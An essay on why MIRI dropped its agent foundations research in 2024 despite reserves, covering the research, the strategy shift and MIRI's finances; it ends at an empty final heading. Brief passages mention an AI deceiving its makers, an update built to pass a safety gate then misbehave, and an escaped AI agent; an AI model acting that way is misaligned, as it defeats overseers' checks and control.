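# MIRI's withdrawal from agent foundations research while its funding was secure

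## What is agent foundations research, and why did MIRI take it up?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. For much of its history, it mainly produced theory. Its researchers used mathematics and philosophy to study what reasoning, goals and self-trust are for an agent that is part of the world it acts in, and they came to call this work agent foundations. In June 2024, MIRI parted ways with the team that did this work, though it had enough money to operate for several more years.

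Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people worried about human extinction and people trying to reason better. It took up agent foundations in 2013 and published a full agenda in December 2014. The agenda got the title "Agent Foundations" in July 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). About half of the researchers' time would go to the second agenda, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), and in 2017 a more engineering-heavy programme became the main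 focus.

### An agent inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees and acts on only through a screen and a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and has no screen or controller. She is smaller than her world, so she can't carry an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can go wrong.

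Theorists have a good account of Alexei. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model AIXI describes an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally clear account of Emmy. They divided the problem into four overlapping questions: how she should compare actions when she will take only one, how she can model a world larger than herself, how she can pass her goals on to a more intelligent successor, and how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

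### Trusting a successor

The problem of the successor goes back to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents much like itself, which in turn approve building others, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) states the broader question as "when can one intelligence trust another?"

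Suppose an agent A acts only after proving, in some formal system of arithmetic, that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system but finds proofs much faster. Building B is also an action, so A must first prove that building it is safe.

1. A can't get this proof by checking B's actions one at a time. If A could work out in advance everything B would do, B would not be the more intelligent of the two.
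2. So A needs a general argument. B acts only when it has proved an action safe; whatever B proves is true; therefore whatever B does is safe.
3. A can confirm the claim about B's rule by reading B's code. The claim that B's proofs are true is harder. Write □φ for "the system proves φ". A has to prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", where φ can be "this action is safe" for any action at all.
4. Here Löb's theorem gets in the way. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for standard arithmetic, whenever the system proves □φ → φ, it already proves φ. If A could complete the general argument, then, it could prove every action safe, the catastrophic ones included.

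A consistent agent therefore never finishes step 3, and B never gets built. This is surprising because A and B use the same system, and A evidently relies on it constantly, yet A can't assert within the system that the system is reliable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies the point to a machine rewriting its own code, which cannot confirm that even the reasoning it used before the change is reliable.

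Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, illustrates step 1. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because if they could, they would have been as strong at chess as it was. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a reference page on the topic, points out that they still had good reason to believe it was playing to win, because they understood how it searched. A needs the same sort of abstract confidence in B, but Löb's theorem blocks the obvious way of getting it in pure logic.

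One way around this problem is to give B a weaker system, which A can prove sound using its own stronger system. But B must then give its own successor a still weaker system, so machines meant to improve lose reasoning power with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which each agent in an endless line can justify the next without falling below a set level of strength. MIRI's researchers regarded such results as partial.

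One objection to this research is that it may not apply to real machines, which estimate probabilities and seldom prove anything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argued that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation because it rests on assumed probabilities. MIRI's 2014 agenda addressed the objection by noting that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic. Later work from inside the field gives the objection more support. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch theorems in which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But one of the theorems depends on the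 assumption that the agent doesn't fall into traps of coordinating with itself, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", and they expect practical advice to be a long way off.

The wider difficulty persists outside the proof-based setting, though. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated gate that accepts or rejects updates to an AI system. It constructs an update that behaves well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. In full generality, then, no gate can both reject every bad update and accept every good one. Limiting the length of the tests and the number of candidates restores a guarantee, but only for the score that the tests measure. Each update in an accepted series can raise that score while lowering true performance. The underlying problem was therefore real, whether or not logic was a good way to approach it.

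### Uncertainty about mathematics

The other problem starts from a gap in probability theory. Most people don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 because they haven't done the calculation, not because they are missing any observation of the world. Probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from ordinary arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Any real machine faces this uncertainty whenever it tries to predict what a program will do or where a plan will lead.

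*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. As trading continues, a slow process produces proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) procedure and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices.

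Suppose a market keeps selling shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for ever larger n, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true. If the digits look random, about one share in ten pays out, so a trader who keeps buying earns an average of 5 cents a share. At 15 cents, a trader who keeps selling earns the same. Only prices that settle near 10 cents stop both traders from profiting indefinitely, and 10% is the sensible probability for anyone who can't compute the digit.

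Garrabrant and colleagues produced an algorithm that meets this criterion and proved that the criterion implies many other properties. The prices come to fit patterns among true and false statements, often long before a proof is found, and in the limit they are logically consistent. The reasoner also gives more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones. This is a form of the self-trust that agent A could not have, but it covers only the reasoner's own later beliefs, not a successor of a different design. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a paper from outside MIRI, calls the result the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

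The result provides a previously missing definition of good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty, and a proof that something computable satisfies it. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources and does not make decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

### Why theory had to come first

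MIRI wanted a definition of this kind. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) begin their case with an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was set to design an oscillator. The circuit it found used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed that trick. A system more intelligent than its designers will find stranger ones, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour outside them. Designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve, and why this system should be expected to solve it. The second question can't be answered until there is a system, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that work on the first could begin at once.

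Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. No machine can search the whole tree, but the description gives programmers an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

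MIRI's researchers conceded that in many fields the application came first and the theory later, but they argued that this order is too dangerous where mistakes kill people. They also argued that ordinary AI research might never supply the theory, because a machine built from poorly understood tricks could become very capable without it. They didn't think people could safely leave the job to AI either, because a machine with reasons to deceive its makers would be a poor choice to research how to remove those reasons.

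The argument is a good reason to want the theory, but a weaker reason to expect it in time. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, they thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, and they accepted the risk that their work would turn out to be irrelevant.

Prosaic alignment, by contrast, is AI safety research that assumes advanced AI will come from methods like today's deep learning, and it works on such systems directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a typical programme, which is to learn what a user wants from the user's feedback and then train an agent to do it. Researchers can try this on existing systems and see whether it fails, which they can't do with a theorem about an ideal reasoner. But they may not know why a system behaves well, or whether it will still do so once it is more capable than its testers. MIRI doubted that anyone could make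 advanced AI safe without techniques more principled than the machine learning of the day. Its critics, including some funders, doubted that MIRI's theory would ever apply to the systems people were building. Neither side could settle the disagreement by experiment, because the advanced systems it concerned did not exist.

### The puzzle

If nobody can yet test which research agenda is right, people may reasonably suspect that funding determines which ones survive. The clearest evidence would come from a funding shock, a sudden gain or loss of money for reasons unrelated to the research. A youth orchestra, for example, suffers a funding shock when the car dealer who sponsors it goes bankrupt.

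A shock of this sort can serve as a natural experiment, an event that changes one factor for some people and not for others, which lets researchers estimate its effect without a designed trial. If a power cut darkens the houses on one side of a street for a week, and the children there start going to bed an hour earlier than the children opposite, the lack of light is probably the reason. In the same way, one could compare research groups that lost a donor through no fault of their own with similar groups that kept theirs, and see which changed what they worked on.

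In 2024, MIRI dropped the research for which it was best known, even though it had money in hand. This seems not to fit the idea that research agendas follow money, since a funded organisation should have no need to drop its agenda.

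## What did MIRI close and what did it build from 2020 to 2026?

When the agent foundations team left in June 2024, agent foundations had not been MIRI's main research for seven years. MIRI had put most of its hopes in the engineering-heavy programme of 2017, lost them by the end of 2020, and then spent about two years looking for something better. Agent foundations was the smaller of the two programmes and ended three and a half years after the other.

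### The 2017 programme

Developers make today's most capable AI systems by gradient descent, in which a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the network's inner workings, and they are hard to understand. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wanted practical foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its researchers were "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and trying to find parts of cognition whose workings people could see. They also experimented with some specific alignment problems.

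The work needed programmers as well as mathematicians. MIRI called 2017 "a big transitional year" because its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming, and it made growth one of its two priorities for 2018. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris mentions conducting most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs and managing a scheme that paid people to study machine learning for three months. He also worked on research that, like most of the 2017 programme, MIRI kept private unless it had a reason to publish.

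In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought smarter-than-human AI might arrive. He didn't know whether they had carried the project out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong, and outsiders had seen too little of the work to settle the question. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

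MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the programme and looking for "new angles of attack". Some staff left for other work. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research or moved on to different experiments.

Agent foundations survived this more or less intact. MIRI had been running it alongside the larger programme, and the public work of 2020 that MIRI found most interesting was theory of the older kind. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" drop the assumption that an agent and its environment are two fixed things with a permanent channel between them. Where the agent ends depends on how one divides up the situation, which fits Emmy, who is part of her world, better than Alexei at his screen. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth, which is Emmy's position if the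 world is too big for her to model.

MIRI warned readers that its publications were unrepresentative of its research as a whole. It published the theory but kept its larger research programme private, which probably explains why outsiders still thought of MIRI as the agent foundations organisation.

### Looking for a plan, 2021–2022

At the end of 2020 MIRI was considering whether to house many approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or continue some ideas from 2017 in another form. It never found a new approach it believed in enough to commit to. In 2021 and 2022 it supported both agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, and explored a few other ideas. It also published long exchanges with other AI safety researchers, and essays on why it thought the world's situation was dire.

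The agent foundations team kept working throughout, though remote work and changes in its membership disrupted it. The bigger change involved Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's two most influential people. By one colleague's account, both spent working hours every day on a technical agenda in 2020, but neither did by 2023. A second colleague agreed but objected to saying that MIRI had "given up", arguing that it would have eagerly pursued a good idea if anyone had come up with one.

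One idea MIRI did try was the Visible Thoughts Project, which it announced in November 2021. It offered a bounty of more than $1 million for a new kind of data set for training language models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI was short of people who could run things, and it also hoped the money would attract somebody who could build an organisation around the data set without much supervision.

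In another attempt, Soares led a small group of young researchers. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a detailed first-hand account of it, written as a dialogue on the discussion site LessWrong that other members of the group later joined. Thomas Kwa started in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three more people joined during 2023. Soares talked with them for about four hours a day, one week in six.

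They began with what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", the possibility that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. The project gradually became a study of idealised goal-directed thinking. Kwa says that for most of the year the group would take up a problem, find it intractable or not really what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months.

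In one example Jeremy Gillen gives, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. He built one around a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which each affects the probabilities of others, so that the agent could replace one part of its picture with a more detailed one and leave the goal unchanged. Barnett pointed out that this agent seemed unable to plan to gather evidence. When Gillen tried to fix that, he found that the agent would have to model its own future planning, which raised the same problems of self-trust that MIRI's theorists had been studying since 2013. Gillen gained more respect for the earlier work, but no insight that would have been new to other people.

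Members of the group disagreed about how bad the year had been. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the output and blamed the group's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Soares withheld many of his detailed ideas because he thought they might help others make AI more capable. Gillen said he had learned more in his few months there than in any other part of his life, but he too called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started around June 2023.

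Soares replied that the mentoring had been Hebbar's idea. He had been happy to fund the group but reluctant to give it much of his own time, and the meetings every six weeks were a compromise. The episode shows how little guidance a new group could expect from MIRI's senior researchers by then, though it was not a full test of what they could do with the subject. Kwa left in September 2023 to look for problems where he could tell sooner whether he was making progress. Barnett was wondering whether the technical side was too hard and they should all "just do communications and politics instead".

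### New leaders and new objectives, 2023

MIRI's leaders were already addressing the general public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that a proposed six-month pause in training the largest AI systems was not enough, and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. He then gave a TED talk, and he and Soares appeared on several podcasts.

In October MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". It also announced that Malo Bourgon, who had handled much of its day-to-day running for years, was now chief executive. MIRI had tried the arrangement from February and made it official in June. Soares became president. He said that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. Growing public awareness of AI had opened some, he said, and Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them.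 Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said reflected the weight his views already carried.

MIRI still funded research under this structure. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical directions were promising, so the board gave each a separate budget for the ones he preferred, in addition to what MIRI funded as a whole. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, to run communications.

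Bourgon explained the strategy more fully in January 2024. MIRI now had three objectives. In policy, it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far better how to make it safe. In communications, it would explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work. In research, it would keep investing in a range of projects, some on alignment and some in support of policy. He expected research to rank below the other two, and doubted that alignment work would succeed soon enough unless governments gave researchers more time.

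Yet Bourgon also promised to continue MIRI's alignment research programmes, and to expand the research team so that it could explain its results better and explore new ideas. In a dissenting note, one colleague argued that research would be MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and should stay a substantial part of its work. The agent foundations team was gone within six months, though a reader of these statements could reasonably have expected it to survive with a smaller share of MIRI's attention.

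### The closures of 2024

The newsletter had lapsed in July 2022. When Harlan Stewart revived it in April 2024, MIRI was still saying that it would support various technical research programmes while prioritising public communication and policy.

The closures began a month later. Harlan Stewart (2024), in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*, reported that MIRI was shutting down the Visible Thoughts Project after two and a half years. Neither of the original hopes had come true, and machine learning had advanced, so a data set that would have been useful to start on in 2022 was not necessarily useful if it arrived more than two years later.

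In June MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results in time. Senior staff had looked at ways to keep the team in some other form before deciding to part with it. The announcement called the team's work "stellar" and a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges.

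MIRI was still hiring and working on policy at the time. The same newsletter welcomed a new member of the operations team, a month after Stewart had introduced two new writers, and reported on comments that MIRI's governance researchers had sent to an American standards agency and four US senators. In the discussion that followed, a MIRI employee said that it still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more directions in future, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves.

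MIRI's later accounts simplify the sequence. In December 2024 MIRI wrote that it had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and had begun its pivot to governance research and raising awareness in 2023. A year later it told donors only that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022. Both statements are fair summaries of MIRI as a whole, but they omit that the research programme that failed in 2020 was separate from agent foundations, whose team left in 2024. Someone who read only these summaries might think agent foundations had failed in 2020 and taken four years to close.

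### Two new teams

By then MIRI had built most of what replaced the research. Its communications team grew from a handful of people in 2023 to roughly seven full-time employees in December 2025. MIRI's count includes Soares and Yudkowsky, its two best-known researchers.

The technical governance team, which does research to support rules and agreements on AI, started in the spring of 2024 with Thiergart and Barnett, who had moved from alignment research to the kind of work he had been wondering about the previous autumn. Stewart said that MIRI wanted five to eight people on the team by the end of the year. Much of the early work was answering governments. In its first months the team sent comments to American agencies on openly released AI models and on government purchases of AI, and to the United Nations on a draft report about governing AI. It also planned to study the limits of "responsible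 scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their systems become more dangerous.

Later the team took on larger questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that advanced AI needs, and what an international halt would look like. In one paper, the team compared four ways the world might respond to AI that was about to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Its researchers also joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025.

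The two teams' work came together in 2025 around Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should prevent anyone from building one. MIRI (2025) described a successful launch as the communications team's "singular goal" for the year. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Some reviewers called it essential and others dismissed it. The governance team helped write a draft treaty that MIRI published alongside the book, then expanded it into a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

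The effect of all this on policy is much less clear. MIRI (2025) reported that members of the US Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive. But it acknowledged that it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

For 2026 MIRI expected to spend about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. More than a quarter of the money was still for research, but that category no longer meant what it had in 2014, because it now included most of the governance work. In the announcement of these figures, MIRI gave alignment a single clause, saying that it continued to support "a small amount" of it in-house. MIRI had therefore not completely dropped its promise of January 2024, but the research team that grew was the one working on how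 governments could stop AI.

### MIRI in 2026

MIRI continued to expand its communications and governance work. It aimed to hire two to eight more people for communications, and the governance team planned an eight-week fellowship for early 2026, paying researchers $1,200 a week to work on problems related to its agenda. After receiving large gifts early in the year, MIRI said in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it could be much more confident about new hires and ambitious plans.

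At the end of June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that its writers and analysts update daily. StopWatch covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for the everyday subjects will also listen to it about extinction. The same update reported that the governance team would present six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading meeting in the field. The book had come out in seven other languages, and MIRI had argued in the Washington newspaper *The Hill* that the United States should lead in coordinating a global halt.

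The most recent items on MIRI's website, from the autumn of 2026, are of the same kind. They include a memo on whether a company or government could switch off an AI agent that had escaped its control, a collection of Chinese statements on governing AI, and a policy piece by the governance researcher Aaron Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. A newsletter from the same months opens with the claim that the global conversation on AI has begun. It was written after the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown.

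## How secure was MIRI's money?

When the agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, MIRI had roughly $17 million, enough for more than two and a half years at its spending rate at the time. But it had not received a very large gift for three years, and it was spending about four times as much as it took in. Whether its funding was secure therefore depends on whether one means its reserves or its income.

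### The accounts

The figures below come from MIRI's annual tax returns, which are public and which the news organisation ProPublica collects on a page titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The last column gives MIRI's runway, or how long its reserves would last if no new money came in. Runway is year-end net assets (what MIRI owned minus what it owed) divided by the following year's spending.

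| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year-end | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | $8.6M | 1.1 years |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M | 1.4 years |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M | 5.6 years |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M | 3.5 years |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M | 3.0 years |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M | 2.1 years |

MIRI, for example, had $19.7 million at the end of 2023 and spent $6.5 million in 2024, so its runway was 3.0 years. The runway figure for 2024 uses the $7.1 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2025. It actually spent $7.7 million, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, which reduces the runway to 2.0 years.

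Net assets are a fair measure of MIRI's reserves because it could easily have spent nearly all of them. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), it ended that year with $8.3 million in cash and $11.4 million in investments, and owed less than $0.2 million. Net assets also rose and fell with the value of the investments, regardless of donations. In 2022 the investments lost $2.43 million, so net assets fell by $5.85 million although MIRI spent only $3.42 million more than it took in.

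MIRI's audited accounts show slightly higher spending than its tax returns. For 2022, the accounts give $5.36 million and the return gives $5.33 million, because the accounts count $32,530 of donated office space as an expense. Donated space also explains most of the gap for 2023, when the accounts give $7.10 million and the return gives $6.88 million. MIRI's December 2024 forecast was further off. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million that year and finish with $16 million in reserves, but it spent $6.5 million and finished with $15.2 million. None of these differences changes the runway by more than a few months.

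### The gifts of 2021

Most of the reserves came from two donors. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it 3,001 units of MKR, a digital token that carries votes in a project on the Ethereum network. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. Under the gift's terms, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, then gave 1,050 ether, the network's currency, worth $4,378,159. His gift had no such limit. Together the two gifts made up about four-fifths of MIRI's contributions that year.

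The locked amount fell by $2.5 million a year, from $11.1 million at the end of 2022 to $8.6 million at the end of 2023. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) gives $6.1 million for the end of 2024. When the team left, MIRI already had access to its 2024 allowance, so $6.1 million was still locked, and the next allowance was only six months away. MIRI had about $11 million available for those six months, in which it would spend a little over $3 million.

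The $6.1 million in the accounts is about half a million more than the remainder MIRI had announced, probably because MIRI recorded the tokens at their value on arrival and then sold them for slightly less. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) supports this explanation. Charities have to show that they draw support from a broad public, but they can leave unusual grants out of the calculation, and MIRI left out $20.46 million of its 2021 gifts. Subtracting Buterin's ether from that amount leaves $16,085,297 for the tokens. Subtracting four yearly allowances of $2.5 million then leaves $6,085,297, exactly the amount still locked at the end of 2024.

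The limits on when MIRI could spend the gift never forced it to cut anything. At the end of each year from 2022 to 2024, it had enough unrestricted money to cover all of the next year's spending, even before the next part of the gift became available.

### Five kinds of pressure

There are at least five ways in which money could have pushed MIRI to drop the team:

- MIRI couldn't pay for the work in 2024.
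- It expected to be unable to pay for it later.
- Its donors had attached conditions that ruled the work out.
- Its donors didn't care for the work, so keeping it would have put future gifts at risk.
- It could afford the work but wanted the money for something else.

MIRI was making its decision about the team in the first half of 2024, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. It wasn't short of money then, and it was hiring for two other teams. Over the year it spent $340,000 fitting out and equipping an office, and at the end of the year it was committed to another $1.25 million in rent. Its cash fell from $8.3 million to $2.2 million, but it still had $12.6 million in investments it could sell. Its auditors, who must consider whether a client can keep going for another year, raised no doubts when they signed its accounts that October.

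In 2019 and 2020, MIRI funded agent foundations and a much larger research programme with little more than a year's spending in reserve. It had more than twice that when it parted with the agent foundations team.

A sceptic has a better case that MIRI expected a shortage. Contributions fell by 98% between 2021 and 2024. The two cryptocurrency gifts exaggerate the drop, but even without them contributions fell from $5.3 million to $0.6 million. In 2024 donations covered only 9% of MIRI's spending. Its reserves shrank every year after 2021 and had nearly halved by the end of 2024.

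MIRI also depended on very few donors. Its three largest contributions were the two gifts of 2021 and a 2020 grant of about $7.7 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which together made up about two-thirds of everything it received from 2019 to 2024. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names ten donors who have each given at least $500,000, and four of them are cryptocurrency investors or developers. MIRI has noticed that such donors give much more when the cryptocurrency markets are booming, so it couldn't count on another year like 2021.

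MIRI's leaders knew they would need more money. Two months before the announcement about the team, Stewart wrote in *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that MIRI planned to raise funds that year because it was growing again. MIRI later said that earlier in 2024 it had expected to have less than two years of reserves by December. It tries to keep at least two years' worth, so while it was deciding about the team, it may well have expected to miss its target.

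But contributions were low partly because MIRI had stopped asking for them. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, and it said that the gifts of 2020 and 2021 had made one unnecessary. Its reserves could also be expected to shrink after a donor gave five years of support at once, so the decline was not necessarily a sign of financial trouble.

The shortfall did not arrive in 2024 either. MIRI spent less than planned and its investments did well, so by its own estimate it ended the year with just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually held when asking donors for money. The team's departure must have lowered spending a little, so the result partly reflects the decision itself. Still, MIRI had not been about to run out of money. It had feared falling below a cautious target, mainly because it wanted to hire.

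**Donors' conditions.** The large anonymous gift limited when MIRI could spend the money, but not what it could spend it on. At the end of 2023, MIRI held only about $422,000 that donors had given for a particular purpose, nearly all of it for AI Impacts, a separate research project that MIRI housed. The accounts list no fund that donors had reserved for agent foundations, communications or policy. The largest block of money that MIRI could not yet spend was due to become available six months after the team left.

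It is harder to test whether MIRI was trying to please its donors, because their preferences don't appear in its accounts. Most of its reserves came from people who gave while MIRI was mainly a research organisation. If MIRI was worried about losing them, continuing to do research was probably the safer course.

In December 2024 MIRI said it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also support its work on communications and policy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the argument for it was simpler and the public had become more interested in the danger from AI, or harder, in which case it would have to scale back its plans drastically. MIRI was inviting donations when it wrote this, so it had a reason to stress the uncertainty. But if it had changed course to attract particular donors, it would probably have had a better idea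 of who they were.

MIRI could also have separated from the team to help the researchers raise money. When it announced their departure, one reader suggested that an independent group might find it easier to raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. MIRI didn't give this as a reason.

**Competition for the same money.** The accounts can't rule out that MIRI wanted the team's money for something else. Its audited spending on research and outreach changed as follows:

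| Year | Research | Outreach | Total spending, including administration and fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.6M | $0.2M | $5.4M |
| 2023 | $5.1M | $0.9M | $7.1M |
| 2024 | $3.2M | $1.8M | $6.5M |
| 2025 | $1.8M | $3.8M | $7.7M |

MIRI spent more in 2025 than in 2023, so it moved money from one use to another rather than saving it. The shift away from alignment was larger than the table shows, because MIRI counts most of its new governance work as research.

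The agent foundations team accounted for a modest part of MIRI's spending. MIRI didn't give the team's size in its announcement, so any estimate is rough. MIRI employed 28 people over the course of 2024 and spent an average of about $232,000 on each, including rent and other overheads. A team of three to six would have made up 11% to 21% of the staff and cost about $0.7 million to $1.4 million a year. The true cost may have been higher, since some of the 28 people worked for only part of the year.

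If MIRI had kept such a team through 2025 and still done everything else it did, its runway at the end of 2024 would have been about 1.6 to 1.8 years instead of 2.0. That is below its target but longer than its runway in 2019 or 2020. MIRI could therefore have afforded the team if it had been willing to accept a runway below its target or to hire more slowly.

This makes competition the most plausible of the five pressures, but it doesn't explain much by itself, because a limited budget doesn't determine which uses of the money an organisation's leaders will prefer. MIRI's leaders had little hope left in the team's work. They had also considered hosting the team with separately raised money and decided against it, which suggests that the strain on MIRI's own budget wasn't the only problem.

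### Money that came later

MIRI's financial position was weaker by the end of 2025. It had $12.4 million in net assets and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, which gave it a runway of about a year and a half. Its runway was clearly below its target for the first time since 2020.

That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to end the year with $10 million without new donations and wanted $16 million, or two years of spending at the new rate, so it set a goal of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI received $1.8 million from about 350 donors and the full match, for a total of $3.4 million. More than two-thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after Christmas Day.

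The fundraiser also gives some evidence about donors' preferences. MIRI called it the largest in its history, although it reached only 57% of its goal. About 155 earlier donors gave 62% of the money and about 195 new ones gave the rest, so the new strategy kept some old supporters and attracted others. These figures don't show how many former donors stayed away because they had preferred the research.

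MIRI ended 2025 with more than the $10 million it had forecast, partly because some of the money from its fundraiser arrived before the end of the year. But MIRI recorded only $2.3 million in gifts and grants for all of 2025, so at least $1.1 million of the fundraiser's total must belong in its 2026 accounts.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered the last $2.9 million of the fundraiser's goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said these gifts and the rest of the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. Adding the full $16.3 million raised to the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold gives $26.3 million, which is closer to 2.6 times as much. At $8 million a year, that would last more than three years.

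MIRI's leaders don't appear to have expected the money that arrived in 2026, so it probably can't explain a decision they made in 2024. In December 2025 they still didn't know whether they could afford one or two more communications hires or many more. After the fundraiser fell short, they expected to spend much of 2026 looking for money, until the anonymous donor contacted them.

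## Why did MIRI's leaders give up research they could afford?

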